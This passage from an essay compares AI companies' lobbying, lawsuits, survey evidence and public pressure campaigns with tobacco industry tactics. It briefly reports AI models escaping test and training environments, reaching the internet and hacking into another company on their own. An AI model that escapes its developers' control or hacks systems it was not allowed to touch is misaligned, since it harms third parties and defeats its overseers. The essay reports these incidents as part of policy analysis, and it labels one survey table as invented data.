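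Other critics focus on companies' charitable and training programmes. *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (Branch, 2026) lists Meta's academy for workers who build data centres, Anthropic's Claude Corps, which places young people in charities, and a project by OpenAI and Microsoft to train teachers. Branch, who works for the consumer group Public Citizen, accepts that these programmes may help some people but considers them an attempt to repair the industry's image.

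AI companies also propose rules of their own. OpenAI sponsored a California ballot initiative called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that its protections for children were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At the national level, a campaign group called Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules overriding state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the group $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors.

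The table sets these activities beside tactics that Savell and colleagues counted.

| Tobacco industry tactic | Times counted | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting voluntary codes | 18 | Safety rules that AI companies write for themselves |
| Promoting a different regulation | 8 | OpenAI's ballot initiative |
| Commissioning or spreading research | 7 | Funding for academic AI researchers |
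| Offering education programmes and similar projects | 6 | Training for teachers and construction workers |
| Seeking a law that overrides local rules | 6 | Leading the Future's federal rules |

AI developers' lobbying and public good works resemble those of cigarette makers, but the resemblance proves less than critics suggest. Any industry that expects regulation is likely to do both, whether or not its product is dangerous. Cigarette makers became notorious because they lied about a product they had reason to think was deadly. Charities also lobby, so developers can fairly object if campaigners treat lobbying as proof of similar guilt.

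AI companies are also more divided than this comparison suggests. Public First, a rival campaign group with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's support could reflect sincere concern, commercial interest or both. Tobacco companies also sometimes saw advantages in regulation. In 1999, while they were contesting the federal drug regulator's authority over tobacco in court, an internal Philip Morris presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on questions about less harmful products, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts*.

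### The November 2026 midterms

Leading the Future and Public First both spend through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, and neither side gained much from the spending.

The most expensive fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center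 Darline." Stan reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The groups' success rates can be misleading, because Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates the problem with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Earlier, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted the crypto and AI industries together and reported that the side they backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election.

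Most Republicans backed by either AI group lost, which is unsurprising in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. A pro-safety group that had supported the same candidates would have done equally badly. Public First therefore exaggerated when it called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation.

Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats. This shows that hostility to the industry can affect how people vote, which is encouraging for politicians who want to regulate AI. But someone can oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use, so the results are poor evidence of a norm against reckless deployment.

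### Companies that warn about their own product

Kayser-Bril, who works for the research group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy by drawing attention to a possible future catastrophe instead of asking for more evidence of present harm. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks.

Kayser-Bril argues that warnings about the end of civilisation serve AI companies well, because they make problems such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small and suggest that only the companies can control what they have built. European politicians were worrying about those problems in 2023 while they negotiated the AI Act. That September the president of the European Commission repeated one of the warnings and praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had drawn up. Some months later she pushed to weaken the act. Kayser-Bril also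 notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it.

This evidence is mostly about timing, so it is also consistent with executives having meant what they said. Kayser-Bril has no internal memo comparable to the Tobacco Institute's. He also wrote in April 2026 that the warnings relied more on films than on facts, but events have since weakened that claim. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own.

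A developer's public warnings affect what campaigners can accuse it of. Suppose a model can help criminals break into hospital computers. A developer that knows this but tells customers it has found no serious risks has deceived them, as cigarette makers did about addiction. If it announces the danger but releases the model without doing anything about it, it has been honest but reckless. If it warns only that AI may one day end civilisation, campaigners would still need its test results to find out whether it knew about the danger to hospitals.

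General warnings thus make it harder to accuse a company of hiding the dangers it has publicised. They also make it somewhat easier to accuse the company of recklessness, because it cannot claim that it had never thought of those dangers. But deployment is reckless only if the company also left a serious risk unaddressed or skipped checks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. He could believe this and still test every model thoroughly. Similarly, a car maker can admit that cars kill thousands of people a year without admitting that its own have faulty brakes.

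Campaigners could make a case whether or not executives' warnings are sincere. Executives who believe the warnings know that their work is dangerous, and those who don't have misled the public, though by exaggerating a risk instead of denying it.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned in an open letter that there was a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI. They asked governments to invest more in protecting hospitals and water systems. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accused the companies of fighting to weaken or block safeguards at the same time. Anyone can check this charge of hypocrisy against public lobbying records, without waiting for a court to release documents. The charge fits Anthropic less well than some other signatories, because Anthropic funds a group that supports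 stronger safeguards.

### Lawsuits over deceit and danger

By June 2026, more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Families had brought several of them over teenagers' suicides. Courts had rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, as a defense. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and wants to hold OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable.

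Florida's case is the closest to the tobacco cases because it alleges deceit. According to WIXY, the state accuses OpenAI of actively downplaying dangerous errors, and being open about distant catastrophes is no defence to that. In September Florida also asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. If the filing caused the pause, it achieved more than most campaigns could hope for, but OpenAI may have had other reasons. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October.

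On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. As evidence, they cite warnings from the companies' executives, including Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". They accuse the companies of recklessness more than deceit. By the next day, no court had ruled on the claims and no company had filed a response.

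Some of the nonprofits' targets go well beyond reckless deployment. The nonprofits want the court to treat developing human-level, superhuman or self-improving AI as unlawful in itself, even if the developer completed every test it promised. They also object to deploying systems that hack into other people's computers or can escape their developers' control, and a campaign for careful releases could support that objection.

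Another lawsuit makes nearly the opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If it succeeds, developers may become afraid to discuss common limits, which would make it harder to establish a norm among competitors.

The nonprofits' use of public warnings could also make executives less candid, just as criticizing disclosed flaws could make safety reports less frank. The Tobacco Institute's memo suggests that cigarette makers denied that smoking was addictive partly because they feared lawsuits.

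### What the AI cases have disclosed

Bot Mutiny quotes executives' remarks from the nonprofits' complaint, which took them from articles. The remarks were public, so they show what executives were willing to say openly. To prove that a particular release was reckless, campaigners would need evidence more like the reports in "Shredder", such as a message in which a manager approves a release knowing that the tests are unfinished.

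Lawsuits over harm to children have come closer to producing such evidence. According to a National Education Policy Center commentary, released court documents show that Meta, Snap and Google hid evidence that their products hurt children. Meta and Google also develop frontier AI models, but evidence about children's safety does not show how carefully they test those models.

Regulators have started asking for more relevant files. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny. But a regulator can read documents without publishing them, and private lawsuits can end before the public learns much. The chatbot company Character.AI settled, and a jury rejected Musk's suit against OpenAI because he had filed it too late. Campaigners then asked California's attorney general to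 compel OpenAI to produce documents about possible conflicts of interest, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026).

The states suing OpenAI could follow Minnesota's example and refuse to settle unless the company publishes its records of safety tests and release decisions. The published records would have to omit details that could help someone misuse a model, a problem that cigarette marketing plans did not raise. The settlement would also not open the records of developers outside the case, including those in China, just as the American tobacco settlements did not open Japan Tobacco's files.

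## Surveys of public and professional attitudes toward AI

Company records can show what managers knew before a release, and surveys could help show whether the public or other engineers would condemn their conduct. But most surveys about AI measure general concern or support for regulation, not disapproval of particular conduct such as skipping a promised test. An engineer who is enthusiastic about AI and opposes most regulation could still disapprove of skipping the test.

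### Concern among the public

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% felt more concerned than excited, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited each year.

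| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

Almost all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the question was worded differently in 2021, but this cannot explain a jump that came after 2022. The total has barely moved since 2023, although AI has become far more capable, but concern kept rising among adults under 30 while it fell among those aged 50 to 64.

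The question was about AI in daily life, not about companies or releases. Respondents were probably thinking in large part about jobs. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Concern about jobs may not reflect disapproval of reckless deployment, because a developer that finishes all its tests may eliminate as many jobs as one that skips them.

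Small differences in question wording can also affect survey results more than years of news do. In an official survey in 2023, 28% of the British public thought that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. In another British survey that year, a little under half saw more risks than benefits. The student newspaper Roar News reports that this share passed 50% in 2026, when researchers at King's College London repeated the second survey's question with 2,055 adults. A campaigner who compared the official 2023 figure with the King's 2026 figure would wrongly conclude that opposition had nearly doubled.

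### Regulation and particular practices

People can support regulation without blaming anyone. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI were at least 4,000 times higher. The survey shows that people want high standards, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to ask for them. It is also unclear what would make a chatbot as safe as a flight, or whether the respondents would think worse of a company that fell short.

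Survey questions about medicine come closer to measuring a norm. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Yet people were generally open to AI doing medical and administrative work if a human reviewed it. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims.

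This suggests that many Americans would object to a hospital that stopped having doctors review an AI system's decisions. However, Yam and colleagues measured what people would be comfortable with, and a patient might be uneasy about such a hospital but blame nobody, or might assume that all hospitals now work this way.

Pollsters can also ask how people would react to a specific act. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) describes seven situations in which people learn that AI helped to make something. Reactions were more negative than positive in all seven, but many people had no opinion either way. The same method would work for AI releases, although the share without an opinion would probably be larger, because few people know what a safety report is. Pollsters would have to explain the practice first, and their wording would more easily sway respondents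 who had just heard of it.

### What AI researchers think

The largest recent survey of AI researchers covers opinions about conduct as well as forecasts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 people who had posted papers on AI. The answers date from June and July 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. Only about 4% of the 99,516 people invited are in the results, and more than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

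Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, but two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. A campaigner could cite the second figure, with the qualification that it covers harm from careful releases as well as reckless ones.

The clearest result about company conduct is that only a quarter of the researchers thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text and images. 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators. In a British public poll, 37% wanted this, but a quarter answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding the "don't know" answers, about half of the public and half of the university researchers were in favour.

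People who build AI can disapprove of training on writing without permission about as much as outsiders do. Yet the practice has been common at AI companies for years, which suggests that private disapproval alone does not restrain them. This practice is also different from reckless deployment, and researchers who object to unauthorized use of writing may be less concerned about deploying a system before testing is finished.

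O'Donovan and colleagues also asked each researcher what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similar disaster. Another 3% named irresponsibility, including one who wrote "Irresponsible deployment of AI to the real-world." These figures don't measure how many researchers worry about careless releases, because someone whose greatest worry is misinformation may also be very worried about them.

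### How much risk is acceptable

Earlier surveys mostly asked researchers for forecasts. In 2023, researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

Some groups' forecasts have since become more alarming. University of Queensland (2026) reports that 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years at 10% or more. These experts are not typical of the field, since nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only nine said they worked for frontier AI companies.

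People's estimates of the chance of an AI disaster don't show how much risk they would accept. One researcher may find a 5% chance acceptable in exchange for curing diseases, while another may find a 1% chance monstrous. In a survey on AI and national security, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) addressed this by comparing respondents' estimates with their own limits. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of respondents thought the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI had already reached the level at which they would push for action.

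In a smaller survey, 77% of 475 members of a leading AI society preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. But almost any developer could claim to offer that balance, so the result doesn't provide a standard for deciding whether to release a system.

Questions about what developers ought to do are more useful. An early example, GovAI's *New Survey*, asked experts which safety practices companies trying to build AGI should follow, and found broad agreement on many of them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked about 250 AI researchers what developers should do about AI that might have experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average response was 0.79 for introducing safeguards now and −0.70 for never building such systems. Researchers can evidently favour precautions while rejecting a ban, and a norm against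 reckless deployment needs that combination. Neither result shows what they would think of a colleague who ignored the precautions.

### Speaking up at work

Surveys of company staff are rarer and weaker. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, describes one by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing shares in the company. In the same survey, 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause the development of AI capabilities.

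The question behind the 82% figure covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, although the figure has attracted attention as a measure of silence about safety. Someone who kept quiet when a salesman exaggerated what a product could do would count. "AI workers" is also a broad category, and an engineer who adds a chatbot to a shopping website has little influence over frontier models. The survey is evidence that fear keeps some people quiet, but it is weaker evidence of how many engineers have hidden a serious danger.

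People who use AI at work report similar fears. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reports on a survey by Writer, which sells AI to businesses. In the survey, 28% of employees had seen an AI tool produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased, and three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour. Fear of reporting matters in organisations such as hospitals, where staff may be the first to notice a failing system.

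None of these surveys shows how many engineers would refuse to work on a reckless release. Refusing an assignment could end an engineer's career, so it is harder than supporting a pause that would apply to everyone. The best available comparison is the earlier experiment in which 42 of 105 software developers said they would write code to cheat an emissions test.

### Why concern may not change behaviour

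People who dislike AI may still use it every day. In *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, McClain (2026) reports that young American adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally, yet most of them use chatbots. A student who uses a chatbot to finish an essay sooner benefits immediately, and giving it up would not save any of the jobs she expects AI to take.

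King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of British adults deliberately limited how much AI they used, largely because of worries about privacy and security. Privacy worries change behaviour more readily than fears about the economy, perhaps because keeping one's medical records out of a chatbot brings an immediate personal benefit. But these people were protecting themselves and may not have thought anyone was breaking a norm.

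AI developers face a similar problem with more at stake. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, and both companies continue to release models. People might sign the statement and carry on working because, as it says, each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

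An engineer may sincerely believe that everyone should slow down and still keep working, because she thinks that her company would lose its influence by slowing down alone, or that a more careless person would replace her if she left. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with a colleague who had resigned that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

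Worry about the pace of AI research also differs from disapproval of particular releases. An engineer could sign the statement and see nothing wrong with publishing a safety report a month late. Another might think the fear of runaway AI is absurd, yet refuse to approve any release whose tests are unfinished. A campaign for careful releases would need the second engineer at least as much as the first, but most surveys would classify him as unconcerned.

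### What professionals think their colleagues believe

To detect pluralistic ignorance, researchers have to ask people both what they think and what they believe others think. None of these surveys of AI professionals reports doing both. O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers whether the public worries too much about AI, but report nothing about what the researchers thought their peers believed. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect whistleblowers in AI, has designed a survey for staff at six frontier developers. Its listed topics include barriers to speaking up and ways of disclosing concerns, but not colleagues' opinions.

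The Movchan survey cannot fill this gap. Silence in meetings could be a sign of pluralistic ignorance, which publishing an anonymous poll would help correct. But an engineer who knows that all her colleagues agree with her may also keep quiet because she fears being blacklisted. She would need legal protection or a secure income to speak up.

The statement by frontier employees may have corrected some mistaken beliefs. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate. However, because the statement was a petition rather than a survey, nobody knows how many of the employees who did not sign disagreed with it, were afraid to sign it or never saw it.

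Psychologists have a simple design that would do better. In 1993 Prentice and Miller asked 132 Princeton students to rate, on an 11-point scale, how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs their work, reports that students thought they were less comfortable than others. They could not all have been less comfortable than average, so many had misjudged their peers. In a related study of 94 students' views on a campus ban on beer kegs, those who thought their views were unusual were less willing to act on them and felt more alienated.

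### A proposed measure of the norm

Researchers could adapt this design to AI and repeat it every year, much as the "Willingness to Restrict Smoking" scale tracks opinion about smoking in different places. They would describe six specific acts and ask three questions about each:

- Is this acceptable?
- Out of every 100 major releases, in how many do you think it happens?
- Out of every 100 of your colleagues, how many would call it unacceptable?

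Respondents answer the last question with a number so that researchers can compare their estimates with the actual percentage. If 80% of engineers call an act unacceptable and they know one another's opinions well, their average estimate should also be about 80%. A much lower estimate would suggest pluralistic ignorance.

The table gives invented results for 200 engineers at an imaginary company. All the figures are percentages.

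| Act | Engineers who call it unacceptable | Average estimate of colleagues who do | Average estimate of how often it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model without a safety report | 80 | 45 | 30 |
| Releasing a model before finishing promised tests | 85 | 50 | 60 |
| Leaving a chatbot unchanged after staff find that it encourages suicidal users | 97 | 94 | 10 |
| Removing a bad result from a safety report | 90 | 86 | 20 |
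| Giving outside testers only two days with a model | 35 | 33 | 70 |
| Leaving details that would help criminals out of a safety report | 8 | 11 | 90 |

At this company, 160 of the 200 engineers object to releasing a model without a safety report, but on average they think only 90 do. They underestimate opposition to releasing a model with unfinished tests by just as much. Publishing the survey results could correct both misperceptions.

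The same approach would fail for outside testing. Most of the engineers accept giving testers only two days and know that their colleagues accept it too, so a campaigner would first have to persuade them that two days is too short. The approach would also achieve little against concealing a bad result or ignoring suicidal users, because the engineers already condemn both and know that their colleagues do too.

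Comparing engineers' estimates of how often an act happens with the actual rate would show whether a campaign that publishes the rate risks a boomerang effect. Suppose engineers guess that 30 of the last 100 major releases lacked a safety report. If the true figure were 10, publishing it would make the practice seem less normal. If it were 60, publishing it could give engineers an excuse to release models without a report.

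The list includes a careful act, leaving out details that would help criminals, as a check. If engineers had no idea what their colleagues thought and always guessed about 50, their estimates for the first two acts would still look like pluralistic ignorance. But they would also guess about 50 for this act, whereas the imaginary engineers guess 11. In a survey of the public, the same item would help identify people who condemn anything an AI company does.

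Engineers may exaggerate their own principles. If some of the 80% who say they object to a missing safety report don't mind, the gap is smaller than it appears. Researchers could test for this with a list experiment, which doesn't require any engineer to admit to a specific view. They would give half of the engineers four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and ask only how many are true of them. The other half would get the same four and a fifth, "I would approve a release without a safety report". If the averages were 2.1 and 2.4, the difference would imply that about 30% of engineers would approve such a release.

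This secrecy makes the estimate less precise. With 100 engineers in each half and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be nearly 30 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 770 engineers in each half, so researchers would probably have to combine responses from several companies and could not tell which company had the problem.

Reaching frontier staff may be harder than writing the questions. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees about support for internal whistleblowing channels. AIWI's survey is anonymous and does not require respondents to name their employer. To exclude impostors, it asks trivial questions that probably only insiders can answer. Researchers could add the 18 questions about the six acts to a survey of this kind, although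 employees who respond to a whistleblowing group may disapprove of reckless releases more than their colleagues do. A company could avoid much of that bias by inviting an independent team to survey its whole staff, including the managers who approve releases.

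## Cases of public and peer pressure on AI developers

In 2025 and 2026, rival researchers, politicians, customers and employees publicly objected to what AI developers were doing, and several companies then made changes. Unlike an engineer's condemnation of a missing safety report in an anonymous survey, these objections put pressure on the companies. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without that pressure, because no similar company made the same decision and escaped criticism.

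The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample, since people hear about a complaint only if someone makes it public. Suppose staff and outside researchers object to 25 planned releases in a year. They raise 20 of the objections privately, and the companies change their plans in 15 cases. They take the other five to the press, and the companies change their plans in two. Someone who studied only the public cases would conclude that pressure works 40% of the time, when the true figure is 68%. Public cases could also overstate how often pressure works, if companies ignore most complaints and journalists mainly cover those that get results.

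### Grok 4's missing safety report

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, one of the most capable models of the time, without a safety report. Nolan (2025) points out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had promised otherwise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and other leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include disclosing what their models can do and how they assessed the risks. xAI also fell short of its competitors' usual practice, since most of them were publishing some safety information about their best models.

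Researchers at rival companies soon objected. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report "reckless". Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* that Boaz Barak of OpenAI had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, "but it's not about competition", he wrote. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

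xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, about six weeks after the release. TIME still reported on 29 August that xAI had not released a report, so either its journalist missed the document or xAI posted it later than the date suggests. The company went on to publish reports for later models. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as that model's release, 17 November.

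Of the recent cases, this one looks most like a developer changing its behavior after its peers complained. But xAI may have always planned to publish a report, since it had apparently finished the tests. It also had customers to reassure, because an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler just before Grok 4 came out. European Union rules requiring developers to document their general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, between the criticism and the report.

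The reports are also weak evidence that xAI became more careful. xAI measured how often Grok 4.1 refused harmful requests by testing it on xAI's own set of requests and having another AI model grade the answers. This can be a sensible test, but readers have to trust that the requests were difficult and the grading was accurate.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "deployment"

Google also signed the Seoul commitments, then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. The table combines TIME's account with a timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

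| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model to the public as "experimental" |
| 3 April | 9 | A Google manager says the model has no report because it is experimental |
| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reports that Google has apparently broken its promises |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short report with little about safety tests |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds a 17-page document with test results |
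| 29 August | 157 | Sixty British parliamentarians criticise Google in an open letter |

Google published the first report within a week after the article by Fortune (2025), so press criticism may have sped up its release. However, Google had already said that it would publish a report once the model left its experimental stage, and it relabelled the model a "preview" on 16 April, so it may have been following its own schedule.

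The parliamentarians' letter, which PauseAI organised, came four months after both documents, so it could not have prompted either. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked Google, for future releases, to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. They also asked it to name every government agency and outside organisation that tested a model, and to give the dates.

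Google replied that it was already keeping its promises. It also answered a question it had avoided in April, telling TIME that Britain's AI Security Institute and three named outside groups had tested the model. It said the institute had received the model only after the release. This was a small gain for the campaigners, but Google made no commitment about its next model.

The request about deployment may matter most, because a promise to publish a report when a model is deployed means little if the developer decides what counts as deployment. Google had called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental while offering it to hundreds of millions of people who used its chatbot for free. The Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared this to a car maker that sells a new vehicle and asks the public to report when the brakes fail. Drunk driving laws avoid this problem because they apply however the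 driver describes the trip.

Google could also have pointed out that its competitors were no better. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and it published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Researchers criticised Meta's report on Llama 4 for being as thin as Google's. PauseAI's British director said he was also concerned about such cases but had concentrated on Google because its AI laboratory is in London. If late reports were this common, however, Google's managers could believe they were doing what their peers did.

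### The ChatGPT boycott

In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic had just refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. According to Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'*, the protesters wanted OpenAI to make a public, legally binding commitment not to help develop tools for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

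OpenAI responded within days. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 3 March that the company was amending the contract. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The amended agreement would bar the use of OpenAI's technology for mass surveillance, according to The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*. This met part of the protesters' demand, but OpenAI and the Pentagon could amend the contract again more easily than they could change a binding public commitment.

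Something other than the boycott could explain the change. Journalists could easily compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which had refused, and OpenAI would have looked bad even if nobody had cancelled a subscription. Altman explained the change by saying that the company had rushed the announcement. OpenAI also responded before it could know how much money it would lose, so if the boycott influenced its managers, it probably did so through embarrassment or fear.

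The size of the boycott is hard to establish. The organisers told Euronews (2026) that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, a figure that later grew to 2.5 million. The count included people who had only shared a message or signed up on a website. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* reports that American users deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as usual on 28 February, but deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and reinstalling it takes a few seconds.

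Cancellations would be better evidence, but people often cancel AI subscriptions anyway. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reports that the biggest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. A service with 10 million subscribers would therefore lose more than 400,000 in an average month without any boycott. Most of those people could truthfully click a boycott's "I cancelled" button, even though they would have cancelled without it.

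ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users by June 2026 (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). That month, its share of the chatbot market fell below 50% for the first time (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). The boycott may have caused some of the lost share, but Google's Gemini was growing quickly anyway. OpenAI evidently changed its contract without a lasting loss of users.

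The boycotters objected to a customer and what it might do. The public may be much harder to recruit over a missing test or a late safety report. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news stories about AI and suicide in August 2025. The team works for campaigning and policy organisations and wanted practical advice, and people who respond to a message in a test may still do nothing. Even so, campaigners would probably do better with the story of a particular child harmed by a careless release than with a complaint about a late report.

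### Employees and OpenAI's pause

A developer can replace a lost subscriber more easily than a leading researcher, so employees should be able to put more pressure on it than customers can. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI developers, was a poor test of this because they asked the American government, rather than their employers, to act, and their bosses agreed with them. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and senior executives at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

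OpenAI and Anthropic immediately welcomed the statement, which was easy to do because it contained no demands on them. They also had a more urgent reason to discuss slowing down. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a laboratory environment, reached the open internet and hacked into another company, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman mentioned the escape when he suggested that AI companies might have to pace their work.

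OpenAI later paused some of its work. It says it paused training and testing in September because an AI agent had escaped from a training environment, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes a pause in parts of its development to the hacking incident. A report that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after Florida went to court made the pause look like a victory for outside pressure. The court case could also have made OpenAI's managers more cautious, but an accident that frightened them is the simpler explanation.

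Accidents and campaigns can reinforce each other. Candy Lightner founded MADD because of a death, and the group then had specific laws to demand whenever another death made the news. When OpenAI's models escaped, the employees had no equally specific demand for their employers. For example, they could have asked companies not to resume training after an escape until outside experts had examined the cause.

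### Grades for safety

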